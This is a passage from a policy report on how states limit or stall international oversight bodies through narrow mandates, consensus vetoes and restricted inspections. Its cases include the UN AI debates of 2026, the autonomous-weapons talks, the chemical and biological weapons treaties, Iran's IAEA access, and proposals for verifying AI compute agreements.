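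The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025, limits the powers of the organisation's staff rather than the subject matter. One clause specifies that the agreement gives the secretariat and the Director-General no authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies, or to impose measures such as travel bans, vaccine mandates and lockdowns.

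The clause has a legal use even though no other article of the agreement gave the secretariat such powers. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that the UN has the powers it needs to perform its duties, even where its Charter does not state them. A secretariat can sometimes extend its role through similar reasoning, and an explicit denial rules this out in advance. Governments also had an innocent reason to include one, since opponents had spent years claiming that the agreement would let the WHO impose lockdowns, and worried voters needed an answer. The clause weakens enforcement more than monitoring, because a secretariat that cannot order a lockdown can still collect data and publish the fact that a country reported an outbreak late. An AI body with a similar clause could report that a company had trained a dangerous model, but could not order it to stop.

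A body without a treaty is even easier to reshape. The international network of AI safety institutes has no treaty, and its emphasis has changed since 2024. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Late that year the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes technical work that is closer to monitoring than "safety" was, so the change need not mean that members test models less carefully. But outsiders can expect less from the network, because a body for the science of measurement has no obvious duty to warn anyone about what it measures.

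### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

Governments still discussed AI and security elsewhere, despite the limit on the panel's mandate. On 23 September 2026 France, which held the Security Council's presidency, convened ministers for a briefing on the risks of the most advanced AI models. The Center on International Cooperation calls it the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain.

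Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, used the American speech to oppose any new global authority. He said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance" (*‘US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’*, News, 2026). He echoed President Trump, who had rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI a day earlier, and urged each country to write its own rules. He said the Council should concentrate on sharing best practices so that countries can build their own capacity (*AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, The Indian Express).

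China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took almost the opposite line on the UN's role. 东南网's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), a detailed Chinese-language report of his speech, lists what he supported:

- better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation on the risks of AI;
- the UN as the main channel for global AI governance, with a larger say for developing countries;
- closer alignment of national strategies, rules and technical standards, leading soon to a global framework with broad consensus;
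- caution in military AI, with humans always keeping the final decision.

He also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai, and defended each country's right to choose its own AI technology. He said companies should accept "regulation by law and oversight by the public", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. The Chinese report does not call for international inspection or for an outside body to verify what a state or company declares.

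China came closer to monitoring in a position paper given to a UN meeting on cybersecurity in July. The paper proposes a global standard and system for testing the cybersecurity risk of large AI models, according to Global Times' *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026). A shared test would let governments compare results, which they cannot easily do now. But Chinese and American companies could test their own models privately and report whatever they liked. The paper also stresses digital sovereignty, which a government could later cite against foreign testers. In November, Fu said at another Council debate that states should use and govern AI responsibly, again in general terms, as People's Daily's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports.

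Others at the UN that week asked for more. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess advanced models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also wanted rapid reporting. A day earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had told the General Assembly that countries should work towards a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Amodei and Guterres thus asked for outside checks more directly than either of the two leading AI powers did.

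### Open rejection or weakening from within?

Kratsios openly told the Council what the United States opposed. His speech took no power from any existing body, since a state can refuse to create a global regulator without weakening the bodies that already exist.

The United States is nevertheless a participant, since it attends the Dialogue and has a veto on the Security Council. If American diplomats use the 2027 consultations to remove any reference to evaluating models from the "common understandings", or press for the panel's terms to end, that will be weakening from within, even though Kratsios announced the policy openly. His openness gives other governments time to plan around the United States, but the body affected would still lose the power.

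China's position is harder to classify. At the Dialogue's launch, it welcomed both UN bodies as platforms for communication and consensus (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*), and it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. Supporting a body with no inspectors does not reduce anyone's powers, so on this evidence China has not weakened the panel either. Its conduct fits the state in the earlier payoff table that prefers a weak body both to a strong one and to staying out, but it also fits a government that sincerely wants inspections and thinks it too early to propose them. China's reply to a concrete proposal for outside testing would distinguish the two.

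Drafting is the hardest conduct to judge, because a body that does not exist yet has no powers to reduce. A critic has to compare the final text with what members would otherwise have accepted. By that standard, the best candidate for weakening in the UN resolution is the change from a negotiated declaration to consultations, but the earlier wording was only a proposal. The states responsible also remain unknown. All members let the text pass, including those that would have preferred a stronger one.

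### A narrow mandate as the price of having a body

Defenders of the UN text can reply that the alternative was no panel at all, because military powers would hardly have let 40 independent scientists examine their weapons programmes. A panel that studies civilian AI is better than none. Once a body exists, its staff gain experience, governments get used to it, and members can add powers when they see the need, as has happened with several bodies.

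The 1985 treaty to protect the ozone layer was an agreement to cooperate on research and exchange information, and it set no limits on any chemical. Two years later, the same process produced the Montreal Protocol, which limited the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. Downs and his co-authors think those limits demanded less of states than they appear to.

The WHO's rules on disease reporting took much longer. By the 1990s they required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS, a new and deadly respiratory disease, spread from China in 2002 and 2003 while the authorities there withheld information. In 2005 the members adopted rules that cover any health emergency of international concern and let the WHO act on reports from sources other than governments.

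After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was checking its declared material. The agency's Board responded in 1997 by approving the voluntary Additional Protocol.

In each case an alarming discovery came first (for the ozone treaty, the hole over Antarctica), and an existing organisation or process was ready to take on the new task. That supports the defenders, since governments would have needed longer to build something from nothing. But these are successes, and other mandates have stayed as they were. The biological weapons treaty still has no inspectorate more than fifty years after states signed it. The IPCC, founded in 1988, is still barred from prescribing policy, though this limit may make it more useful.

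The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 may have been AI's alarming discovery. Two months later, the United States told the Security Council that rapid advances in AI were no reason for new global governance structures. By then the United States and China had moved towards a narrow bilateral deal on AI incidents, which suggests that a scare can produce cooperation without giving an international body more power. After SARS, by contrast, the WHO's members gave the new duties to the WHO itself.

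Some limits hinder later growth more than others. The ban on prescriptive reports does the panel little harm, because a government can draw its own conclusions from a clear finding. Reliance on existing resources matters more, since a panel with few staff of its own will have trouble taking on tests or inspections even if members approve them. A clause like the one in the Pandemic Agreement would be worse for a future AI regulator, because members would have to repeal it before granting the powers it rules out.

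Negotiators who accept a narrow mandate to reach agreement can ask for something in return, such as a fixed date on which members must reconsider the limits. The second revision of the UN text came close to this by providing that a review of both bodies "shall" take place. Under the adopted version, the Assembly "may" consider whether their terms continue, so states that accepted a narrow mandate have no guarantee of a debate about expanding it.

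## Blocking decisions under the consensus rule

Under a consensus rule, a body's work depends on separate agreements about the agenda, the timetable, who may attend and what the report will say. A member can block any one of these agreements without opposing the body's purpose. On 16 November 2026, Russia kept a UN conference on autonomous weapons from adopting its agenda. The same day, Russia's representative promised "full, positive and constructive support", according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

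### The odds of unanimity

Consensus gets harder to reach as a body grows, even if every member is nearly always willing to agree. If each member accepts a text with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n members accept it is pⁿ. The table shows this chance when p is 0.99.

| Membership | n | Chance that all accept |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on Disarmament | 65 | 52% |
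| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 128 | 28% |
| United Nations | 193 | 14% |

For the Conference on Disarmament to agree nine times out of ten, each member would have to accept about 99.84 per cent of texts. A meeting usually needs several decisions. If it needs five, and each has an independent 52 per cent chance of passing, all five will pass about 4 per cent of the time.

Real objections are not independent, because governments follow their allies, share interests with them and dislike standing alone. If all 65 members always made the same choice, the text would pass 99 per cent of the time. But opposition also tends to be concentrated in the few states with most to lose, which makes agreement less likely. Suppose 64 members always accept and one accepts 35 per cent of the time. The average acceptance rate is still 99 per cent, yet the text passes only 35 per cent of the time,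 and it would pass no more often in a body of ten that included the same reluctant member.

Negotiators also rewrite texts to win over objectors, so outright failure is rarer than the consensus rule suggests, but the texts that pass are weaker. A state can stay quiet while another objects, so a count of public objections may understate the opposition. During the November conference, a diplomat told the news agency AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. According to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, Brazil's ambassador answered that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries stood behind Russia.

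### Objecting to everything except the purpose

An agenda lists the subjects a meeting may take up but does not oblige anyone to negotiate them. The Conference on Disarmament's agenda for 2026, for example, has eight items and begins with the nuclear arms race, according to a Conference document. A separate decision, the programme of work, sets which subjects members will negotiate and in which committees.

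Members can also dispute the status of a meeting. In an informal session, delegates can talk but cannot make formal decisions, and outsiders often cannot follow the discussion. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, lists disputes over a meeting's status among the methods some states have used in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), along with refusing to confirm the rules of procedure and blocking observers. In November 2025, the annual meeting of the convention's parties, originally planned for three days, lasted 31 minutes. Finding someone willing to preside over the 2026 review conference had been hard, which Varella attributes to how earlier meetings had gone.

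Keeping observers out also makes it harder to tell who blocked what. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group, reported that when the parties negotiated a new mandate for their experts in 2023, they did not let civil society groups follow the discussion.

Even when a meeting produces a draft report, a state can block it over a few paragraphs. In 2022 Russia blocked the final text of a four-week review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The text ran to more than 30 pages, but sources close to the talks told reporters that Russia objected mainly to passages on the Ukrainian nuclear plant its army occupied (Al Arabiya's *Russia blocks adoption of nuclear disarmament text at UN* (2022)). Russia called those passages political. At the previous review, in 2015, the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a text over its plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons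 of mass destruction.

Removing disputed passages does not guarantee agreement either. By the end of the 2026 review, negotiators had cut a reference to Iran's non-compliance, expressions of concern about North Korea's nuclear programme and a direct call for new arms talks between Washington and Moscow. The review still failed, for reasons that were not immediately clear, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

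A member that dislikes a text can register its dissent without blocking the decision. At the 2006 review of the conventional weapons treaty, one delegation "did not join the consensus" on explosive remnants of war because it found the text too weak, but it did not oppose the text's adoption, according to a United Nations record.

### The Conference on Disarmament

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention and then the nuclear test ban treaty, but it has not negotiated a treaty since 1996. That year it could not adopt the test ban text because India objected. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which passed it by 158 votes to 3.

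The next proposal was a ban on producing fissile material, the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. Members agreed on a negotiating mandate in 1995 and held talks for a few weeks in 1998, but did not renew them the following year. For several years after that, China refused to start talks on fissile material without talks on weapons in space, which the United States refused to hold. Under the consensus rule, this dispute was enough to prevent a ban without either country having to oppose one.

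In May 2009 the members finally adopted a programme of work. It provided for negotiations on fissile material and for discussions on nuclear disarmament, space weapons and security assurances to states without nuclear weapons. Pakistan let the programme pass, but over the summer it objected to the practical arrangements, such as the schedule and the choice of chairs, until the session ran out. A programme lasts only one annual session, so the members had to start again in January 2010, and this time Pakistan refused outright.

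Pakistan argues that a ban on future production alone would lock in India's advantage in existing stocks. It also points to a 2008 decision by nuclear exporters that lets India import uranium for its power stations, which frees India's own uranium for weapons. This looks like a real security objection, since Pakistan has said for years that a treaty covering existing stocks would meet it. But Pakistan presumably knows that several nuclear powers want to leave those stocks out.

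Critics reply that Pakistan could make its case during the negotiations and still veto the final treaty. That may not have reassured Pakistan, given what happened with the test ban. India vetoed that treaty at the end of negotiations, but other states took the text to a forum that decides by vote. A government that fears the same treatment has good reason to block negotiations from starting.

Pakistan was not always the only obstacle. Reaching Critical Will reported that by June 2013 Pakistan had blocked every draft programme presented since 2009 but was ready to support a new one. Russia called the new draft the only pragmatic way forward, and supporters of the draft argued that discussion could help prepare for later negotiations. The draft still failed, and Russia, Germany and New Zealand acknowledged that there was no consensus on it.

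In 2022 the Conference turned to subsidiary bodies to discuss selected topics. Each body had to agree its report by consensus, and the full Conference then had to adopt it by consensus (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Any member could therefore block a conclusion at either stage.

Pakistan's ambassador, whose country held the presidency at the end of the 2026 session, compared the forum to a bus that is not at fault when its passengers cannot agree on a destination (Associated Press of Pakistan's *International security environment deteriorated markedly*). That is a fair defence of the forum's facilities and staff, but its consensus rule allows any single member to block a decision.

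The Conference never had any monitoring powers, so what the deadlock has blocked is a possible treaty with inspections. The 1995 mandate called for a fissile material ban that was "effectively verifiable".

### Ten years of talks on autonomous weapons

The closest AI case comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary devices and blinding lasers. In December 2016, its parties decided to set up a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons (United Nations, *Final report*, 2017). The group's draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes these as weapon systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The draft is based on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a state can reopen a paragraph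 it accepted months earlier because of a dispute about another one.

In 2018 a clear majority of the participating states proposed starting treaty negotiations in 2019. Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed any work aimed at a treaty but wanted the talks to continue (Human Rights Watch, *Majority call for a new ban treaty to retain human control*, 2018). The 2018 meeting produced more than 20 non-binding principles and recommendations. The 2021 review conference also referred the subject back to the experts, and the Swiss delegation regretted that some countries were misusing the consensus rule (Stern, *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*).

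The mandate became more specific over the years. In 2022 the parties told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations). A year later the experts' task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations). An instrument is something definite, like a protocol or a declaration, but the phrase "without prejudging its nature" left open whether it would bind anyone.

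The experts adopted their final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026. It kept a description of the weapons, the principle that compliance with international law requires human control, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what went out after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes:

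- references to the design and development of the weapons;
- international law other than the law of armed conflict;
- ethical considerations;
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

The cuts matter for monitoring, though Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and had reason to stress them. Without traceability, an investigator may not be able to establish why a weapon selected its target. An agreement that does not cover development gives outsiders no grounds to ask questions until the weapon is in use. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that Belgium had warned in March against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

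### Where the main states stand

The United States has long preferred a non-binding text. In 2021 its delegation argued that such a text would clarify what international law already requires and encourage responsible behaviour. Russia does not want to commit itself in advance. In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, where every UN member has a seat, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against.

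China abstained. A French analyst described its policy to AFP as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". In 2018 China said it favoured a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once started, which few armies would want to build.

India was among the countries that blocked binding rules on autonomous weapons in 2021, according to unnamed sources quoted by Reuters. The Russian state broadcaster RT relayed their account in *UN talks on killer robots fail* (2021). India also voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on these weapons in 2023. It was not among the five opponents in October 2026, but that alone does not show that it now wants a treaty.

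By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, and 70 of them were parties to the convention, more than half of its membership. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama put forward the proposal for November. Pakistan, which has done more than any other state to defend its veto in another Geneva forum, had sided with the frustrated majority in this one by endorsing an earlier joint statement in favour of negotiations.

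### The November 2026 review conference

Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reports that in the week before the conference opened, two annual meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, ended without adopting their agendas. Russia would agree to proceed only if observers spoke at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". If any party complained of a breach, the chair would have to stop the whole observer session.

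Russia was targeting the European Union, an observer since 1995, which had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Those speeches did bring another dispute into the discussions, but Russia's conditions would have let any single state silence every observer, including humanitarian groups. Ireland called this "a prospective veto". The United States also objected to the conditions, even though it disliked the idea of a treaty as Russia did.

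At the review conference, the same dispute pushed most of the week's discussion into closed informal sessions. A clear majority of negotiators there supported a proposal for a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to the proposal. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, and parts of the account rely on what delegates said in the corridors.

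| Time | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
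| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. This position is hard to bargain with because nobody in the room can change his instructions and only Moscow can confirm them. The treaty's supporters first gave up the binding protocol, but they still failed to keep the word "negotiate" in the text.

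The 2022 mandate already used the word "elaborate", so on that word the parties ended four years of talks where they began. But the experts must now elaborate "an instrument" rather than "possible measures". They have two years to do so and must recommend whether it should become a binding protocol (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026)). Supporters also kept the deadline, although the United States had wanted five years, according to Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. A member of one campaign group called it "pushing the can down the road" (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)).

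The procedural fight did its clearest damage by preventing the parties from reviewing how well they were carrying out the convention and its existing protocols, as they do every five years. This review is one of the few ways in which they check on one another, so blocking it counts as weakening from within under this report's definition, whatever Russia thought of the European Union's speeches. Refusing to negotiate a new protocol does not count, because it leaves existing powers unchanged.

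### What the veto protects

Governments that defend consensus argue that an arms agreement is worth little without the states that have the arms. A majority could vote for strict limits on autonomous weapons, but if Russia, the United States and Israel stayed out, the limits would mostly bind countries that do not make such weapons. Consensus keeps the military powers in the negotiations. In an August 2013 debate, many of the delegations that wanted to keep the rule, including Pakistan, Russia, Iran, India, Algeria and the United States, also pointed out that the Conference on Disarmament had negotiated treaties under it (Reaching Critical Will).

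The test ban gives this argument some support. The General Assembly could outvote India but could not make it join. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the treaty has never entered into force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, including India. The vote was still useful because the treaty's provisional organisation runs a worldwide monitoring network, which detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. A successful Indian veto would probably have prevented the network from being set up.

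The argument from a right not to be bound is weaker as a defence of the veto itself. A protocol to the CCW binds only the states that consent to it, so Russia could have let the others negotiate one and then declined to join. The veto instead gives Russia a say over rules for other countries. Russia may still want that say to protect real interests, since a treaty among a hundred states could stigmatise a weapon it uses, and a practice that enough states follow can become law for everyone.

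Consensus has not brought the military powers under any firm limits either. They accepted the 2018 principles, the mandates that followed and the September 2026 report, all of which required little of them. Downs and his co-authors would call such agreements shallow, and Chatham House warns of lowest-common-denominator results in UN negotiations on AI more generally.

The case for a veto is weakest on procedural questions, because states take on no legal duty when a meeting adopts its agenda or decides when an observer may speak. Even the United States, which wanted the consensus rule kept firmly in place, accepted in 2013 that some smaller procedural questions might not need it. Many international bodies settle such disputes by vote. But procedural decisions can determine substantive outcomes, as Pakistan had reason to fear in 2009, and a state that expects to lose will call every procedural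 question important.

Supporters of a rule can also leave a forum that requires consensus, as they did in 2013 when they took the Arms Trade Treaty to a majority vote. The chair of the expert group on autonomous weapons warned in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty (Le Poidevin). The veto is even stronger where members cannot easily leave, and the United States has used it at the World Trade Organization to keep judges' seats empty. In the weapons talks, the experts must now agree on an instrument by consensus, and the parties must then agree by consensus on whether it is binding. This gives Russia and the United States at least two more chances to object before the end of 2028.

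## Limiting what inspectors may see

A government can accept inspections in principle and then restrict them through the terms of each visit. Those terms answer six questions.

| Question | Answer that helps inspectors | Answer that limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Which sites count? | Any place where a breach could occur | Only sites the state has declared |
| How much notice does the state get? | Hours | Weeks |
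| Who may inspect? | Staff the body chooses | Staff the state accepts and can later reject |
| What may they measure or copy? | Whatever they need to test a declaration | A short agreed list |
| May samples or data leave? | Yes, for independent analysis | No |
| Who may refuse a visit? | Nobody, or only a large majority of the council | The inspected state |

Suppose inspectors can prove a breach only if they reach the right site, arrive in time, recognise what they see and confirm it in a laboratory. If each step independently has a 90 per cent chance of success, they have about a 66 per cent chance of proving the breach. If a state wins a concession that cuts the chance for one step to 10 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 7 per cent. A treaty can therefore give inspectors generous rights on most points and still leave them unlikely to prove a breach.

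### A biological weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention does not settle any of the six questions. Its 189 members have no independent inspection body, as Prior notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026). A member that suspects another of a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council.

In 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections. By the spring of 2001 the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, who chaired the talks, had produced a compromise draft of about 200 pages. It required states to declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and production plants. A new organisation would have visited declared sites at random, asked about doubtful declarations and investigated suspected breaches. The draft already allowed for a lot of secrecy, since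 the host of a random visit would have decided how much the visitors saw.

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and said that further changes to the text would not help. It gave three main reasons:

- The inspections would not catch cheats, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons.
- Visitors could learn secrets about American biodefence and about the products of drug and biotechnology companies.
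- The protocol could weaken the export controls that keep dangerous materials from suspect countries.

The first two reasons, that visits were too weak to expose a cheat and strong enough to expose a secret, can both be true if an honest laboratory shows visitors its real work and a dishonest one prepares for them. Supporters of the protocol replied that even weak visits would add to other evidence, and that the chemical industry was already subject to inspections. Six weeks after the rejection, the New York Times revealed secret American biodefence projects, including a test plant that officials had built from commercial parts. The US government called the projects defensive. The report showed that it had real secrets to protect, and also why other countries might want to inspect its laboratories.

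Other delegations had also disliked parts of the draft, and several developing countries wanted fewer export controls. But the talks worked by consensus, so the American rejection was enough to end them. That December the United States also proposed to terminate the negotiating group's mandate, and the members suspended their review conference for a year. Refusing the protocol took no power from the convention, but trying to close the only group working on inspections comes closer to weakening it from within.

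The lack of inspectors later hurt the United States too. In 2022 Russia accused it of running military biological programmes in Ukraine and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only China voted with Russia, so the proposal failed. But there was no standing inspectorate to visit the laboratories and publish a finding that might have settled the matter.

In December 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen it, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. After its session in August 2026, the group had five negotiating days left and no final report, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. Delegates had made progress on a mechanism to review new science and technology, including how often it would report. They remained divided over transfers of biological materials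 and know-how. Some states want to make these transfers easier, while others want to keep the right to restrict them. The group should send its recommendations to a review conference in 2027.

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead work on an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Such a system might help analysts search trade records or scientific papers for warning signs. Without inspection rights, though, it would depend on what governments and companies chose to release and what intelligence agencies could find.

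### Challenge inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, gives inspectors much stronger rights. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit declared plants. Any member can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any place in another member's territory, declared or not.

The OPCW's 41-state Executive Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection that one member state has requested of another. Three-quarters of all its members, or 31 states, must vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If the council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. If each inspection instead needed approval from a majority of the council, the accused state would only have to keep the accuser from getting 21 votes,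 rather than win 31 itself.

The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, and it must let them onto the site within 108 hours of their arrival. While they wait, they can watch vehicles leaving the site. Once inside, they work under managed access, which lets the state remove confidential papers, cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether relevant chemicals are present. The state may also ask the inspectors to enter only a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in some other way.

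No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the United States has publicly accused Russia, Syria and Iran of breaking the convention. Members may be reluctant because an accuser might have to reveal how it learned of a site, and because the accused could claim to have been cleared if inspectors found nothing, or respond with a request of its own. Governments also have less confrontational options. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to identify the chemical but did not request an inspection in Russia.

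It is hard to call this weakening from within, because any member could still use the right. The right may even deter some cheating. But after almost three decades without use, it has become harder to use, because the first request would look extraordinarily hostile. The stopping rule limits the council's ability to block a request, but it doesn't encourage governments to make one.

### The American exceptions

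In 1998, Congress passed the law that implements the chemical weapons treaty in the United States. The law allows the president to refuse an inspection if it may threaten national security interests. It also prevents inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis.

The convention gives members no such right of refusal and provides for analysis at approved laboratories in several countries. Some of those laboratories are in the United States, so inspectors could still have a sample tested. But if the United States were under suspicion, a rival would have good reason to doubt a result that came only from laboratories there.

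Defenders of the law could point out that the treaty needed the consent of a sceptical Senate, and that the American constitution limits searches of private property. The convention allows for constitutional rules on searches, so it permits a warrant requirement. The president's power to refuse an inspection goes further, because it depends on his own judgement of the national interest. No state has requested a challenge inspection, so no president has had to decide whether to block one.

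The United States has hosted many routine inspections under the convention, and its lawmakers may have wanted only a safeguard for emergencies. But the law still clearly fits this report's definition of weakening from within, because a member gave itself a veto that the treaty does not allow. American officials would probably have called the same law a loophole if Russia or China had passed it, and either country can now cite the American example.

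### Iran's cameras and inspectors

Iran restricted inspections in stages, well before the attacks of June 2025. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had followed voluntarily under the 2015 nuclear deal. In June 2022, after the IAEA's Board criticised it, Iran removed 27 cameras that the agency had installed under the same deal. About 40 cameras stayed in place under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement. Iran argued that it could reduce its compliance with the deal because the United States had already left it.

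Some of the missing cameras had covered workshops that made centrifuge parts. New cameras would not have shown how many parts the workshops had made without cameras in place, so the agency lost information it could not fully recover.

In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several IAEA inspectors, about a third of the agency's most experienced group for the country. Iran had the right to do this, but the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, called it disproportionate and unprecedented. Iran still accepted other inspectors, but the agency lost some of the people who knew Iran's enrichment plants best.

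The bombing then created a far more serious obstacle. According to Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*, inspectors returned in autumn 2025 to several facilities that the June attacks had not damaged. But Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) names the Bushehr power plant as the only facility inspectors had visited since June 2025. In both accounts, the damaged sites stayed closed. Inspectors last visited Bushehr from 12 to 15 September 2026, but its low-enriched Russian fuel is not the agency's main concern.

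The main concern is 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but have not done so for more than sixteen months. The agency also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran announced just before the 2025 attacks. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing began.

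Iran has told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens further attacks. On 15 November 2026 its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access until the war ends for good and Iran's conditions are met. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that he also suggested the agency's request was probably meant to measure how well American weapons had worked. Four days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

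Iran has reason to fear that a visit could help the United States and Israel choose targets, since it would show which halls survived and the two countries bombed Iran again in February 2026. Iraq posed the same problem in the 1990s. But the agency still cannot account for the uranium, and Iran's earlier restrictions make it harder to believe that safety is its only reason for limiting access. The agency has suggested that Iran restore access through gradual, technical steps, and an offer to check only the uranium would test Iran's motives.

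### What AI inspectors would need

Most detailed proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that a state used its declared chips as it claims, and that it has no large undeclared uses. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so most universities and small companies would fall outside the rules.

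Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, three based on technology and three on people. In principle, any one could verify compliance by itself, and together they would make up for one another's weaknesses. But each depends on legal rights that a treaty could withhold.

| Layer | How it works | Right it depends on | What inspectors lose without it |
|---|---|---|---|
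| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of what they ran | To examine chip designs and receive the records | Direct evidence of what a chip ran |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data that passes between chips | To install sealed devices and leave them in place | A record of activity between visits |
| Sensors and repeated work | Meters help estimate total computing, and a trusted site repeats some of the declared work | To measure power use and send protected data to the trusted site | A check that the declared work accounts for the chips' time |
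| Whistleblowers | Staff report breaches confidentially | For staff to contact the body without punishment | Warnings from people who know of a breach |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | To choose whom to interview and see them alone | Testimony the state has not selected |
| National intelligence | Other states gather their own evidence | To submit that evidence to the body | Leads about undeclared sites |

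The last layer of monitoring, states' own intelligence gathering, needs the least cooperation because states already spy on one another. In older arms treaties, Washington and Moscow supported it by promising not to interfere with each other's satellites. But a treaty can forbid an international body from acting on evidence from a single government, and a body that does act on such evidence has to ask other states to trust a rival's intelligence.

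*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations. Six include challenge inspections, five protect whistleblowers, and four use interviews or human intelligence. The paper assesses technical feasibility but not legal, commercial or sovereignty objections, which did the most to weaken verification in the biological, chemical and Iranian cases.

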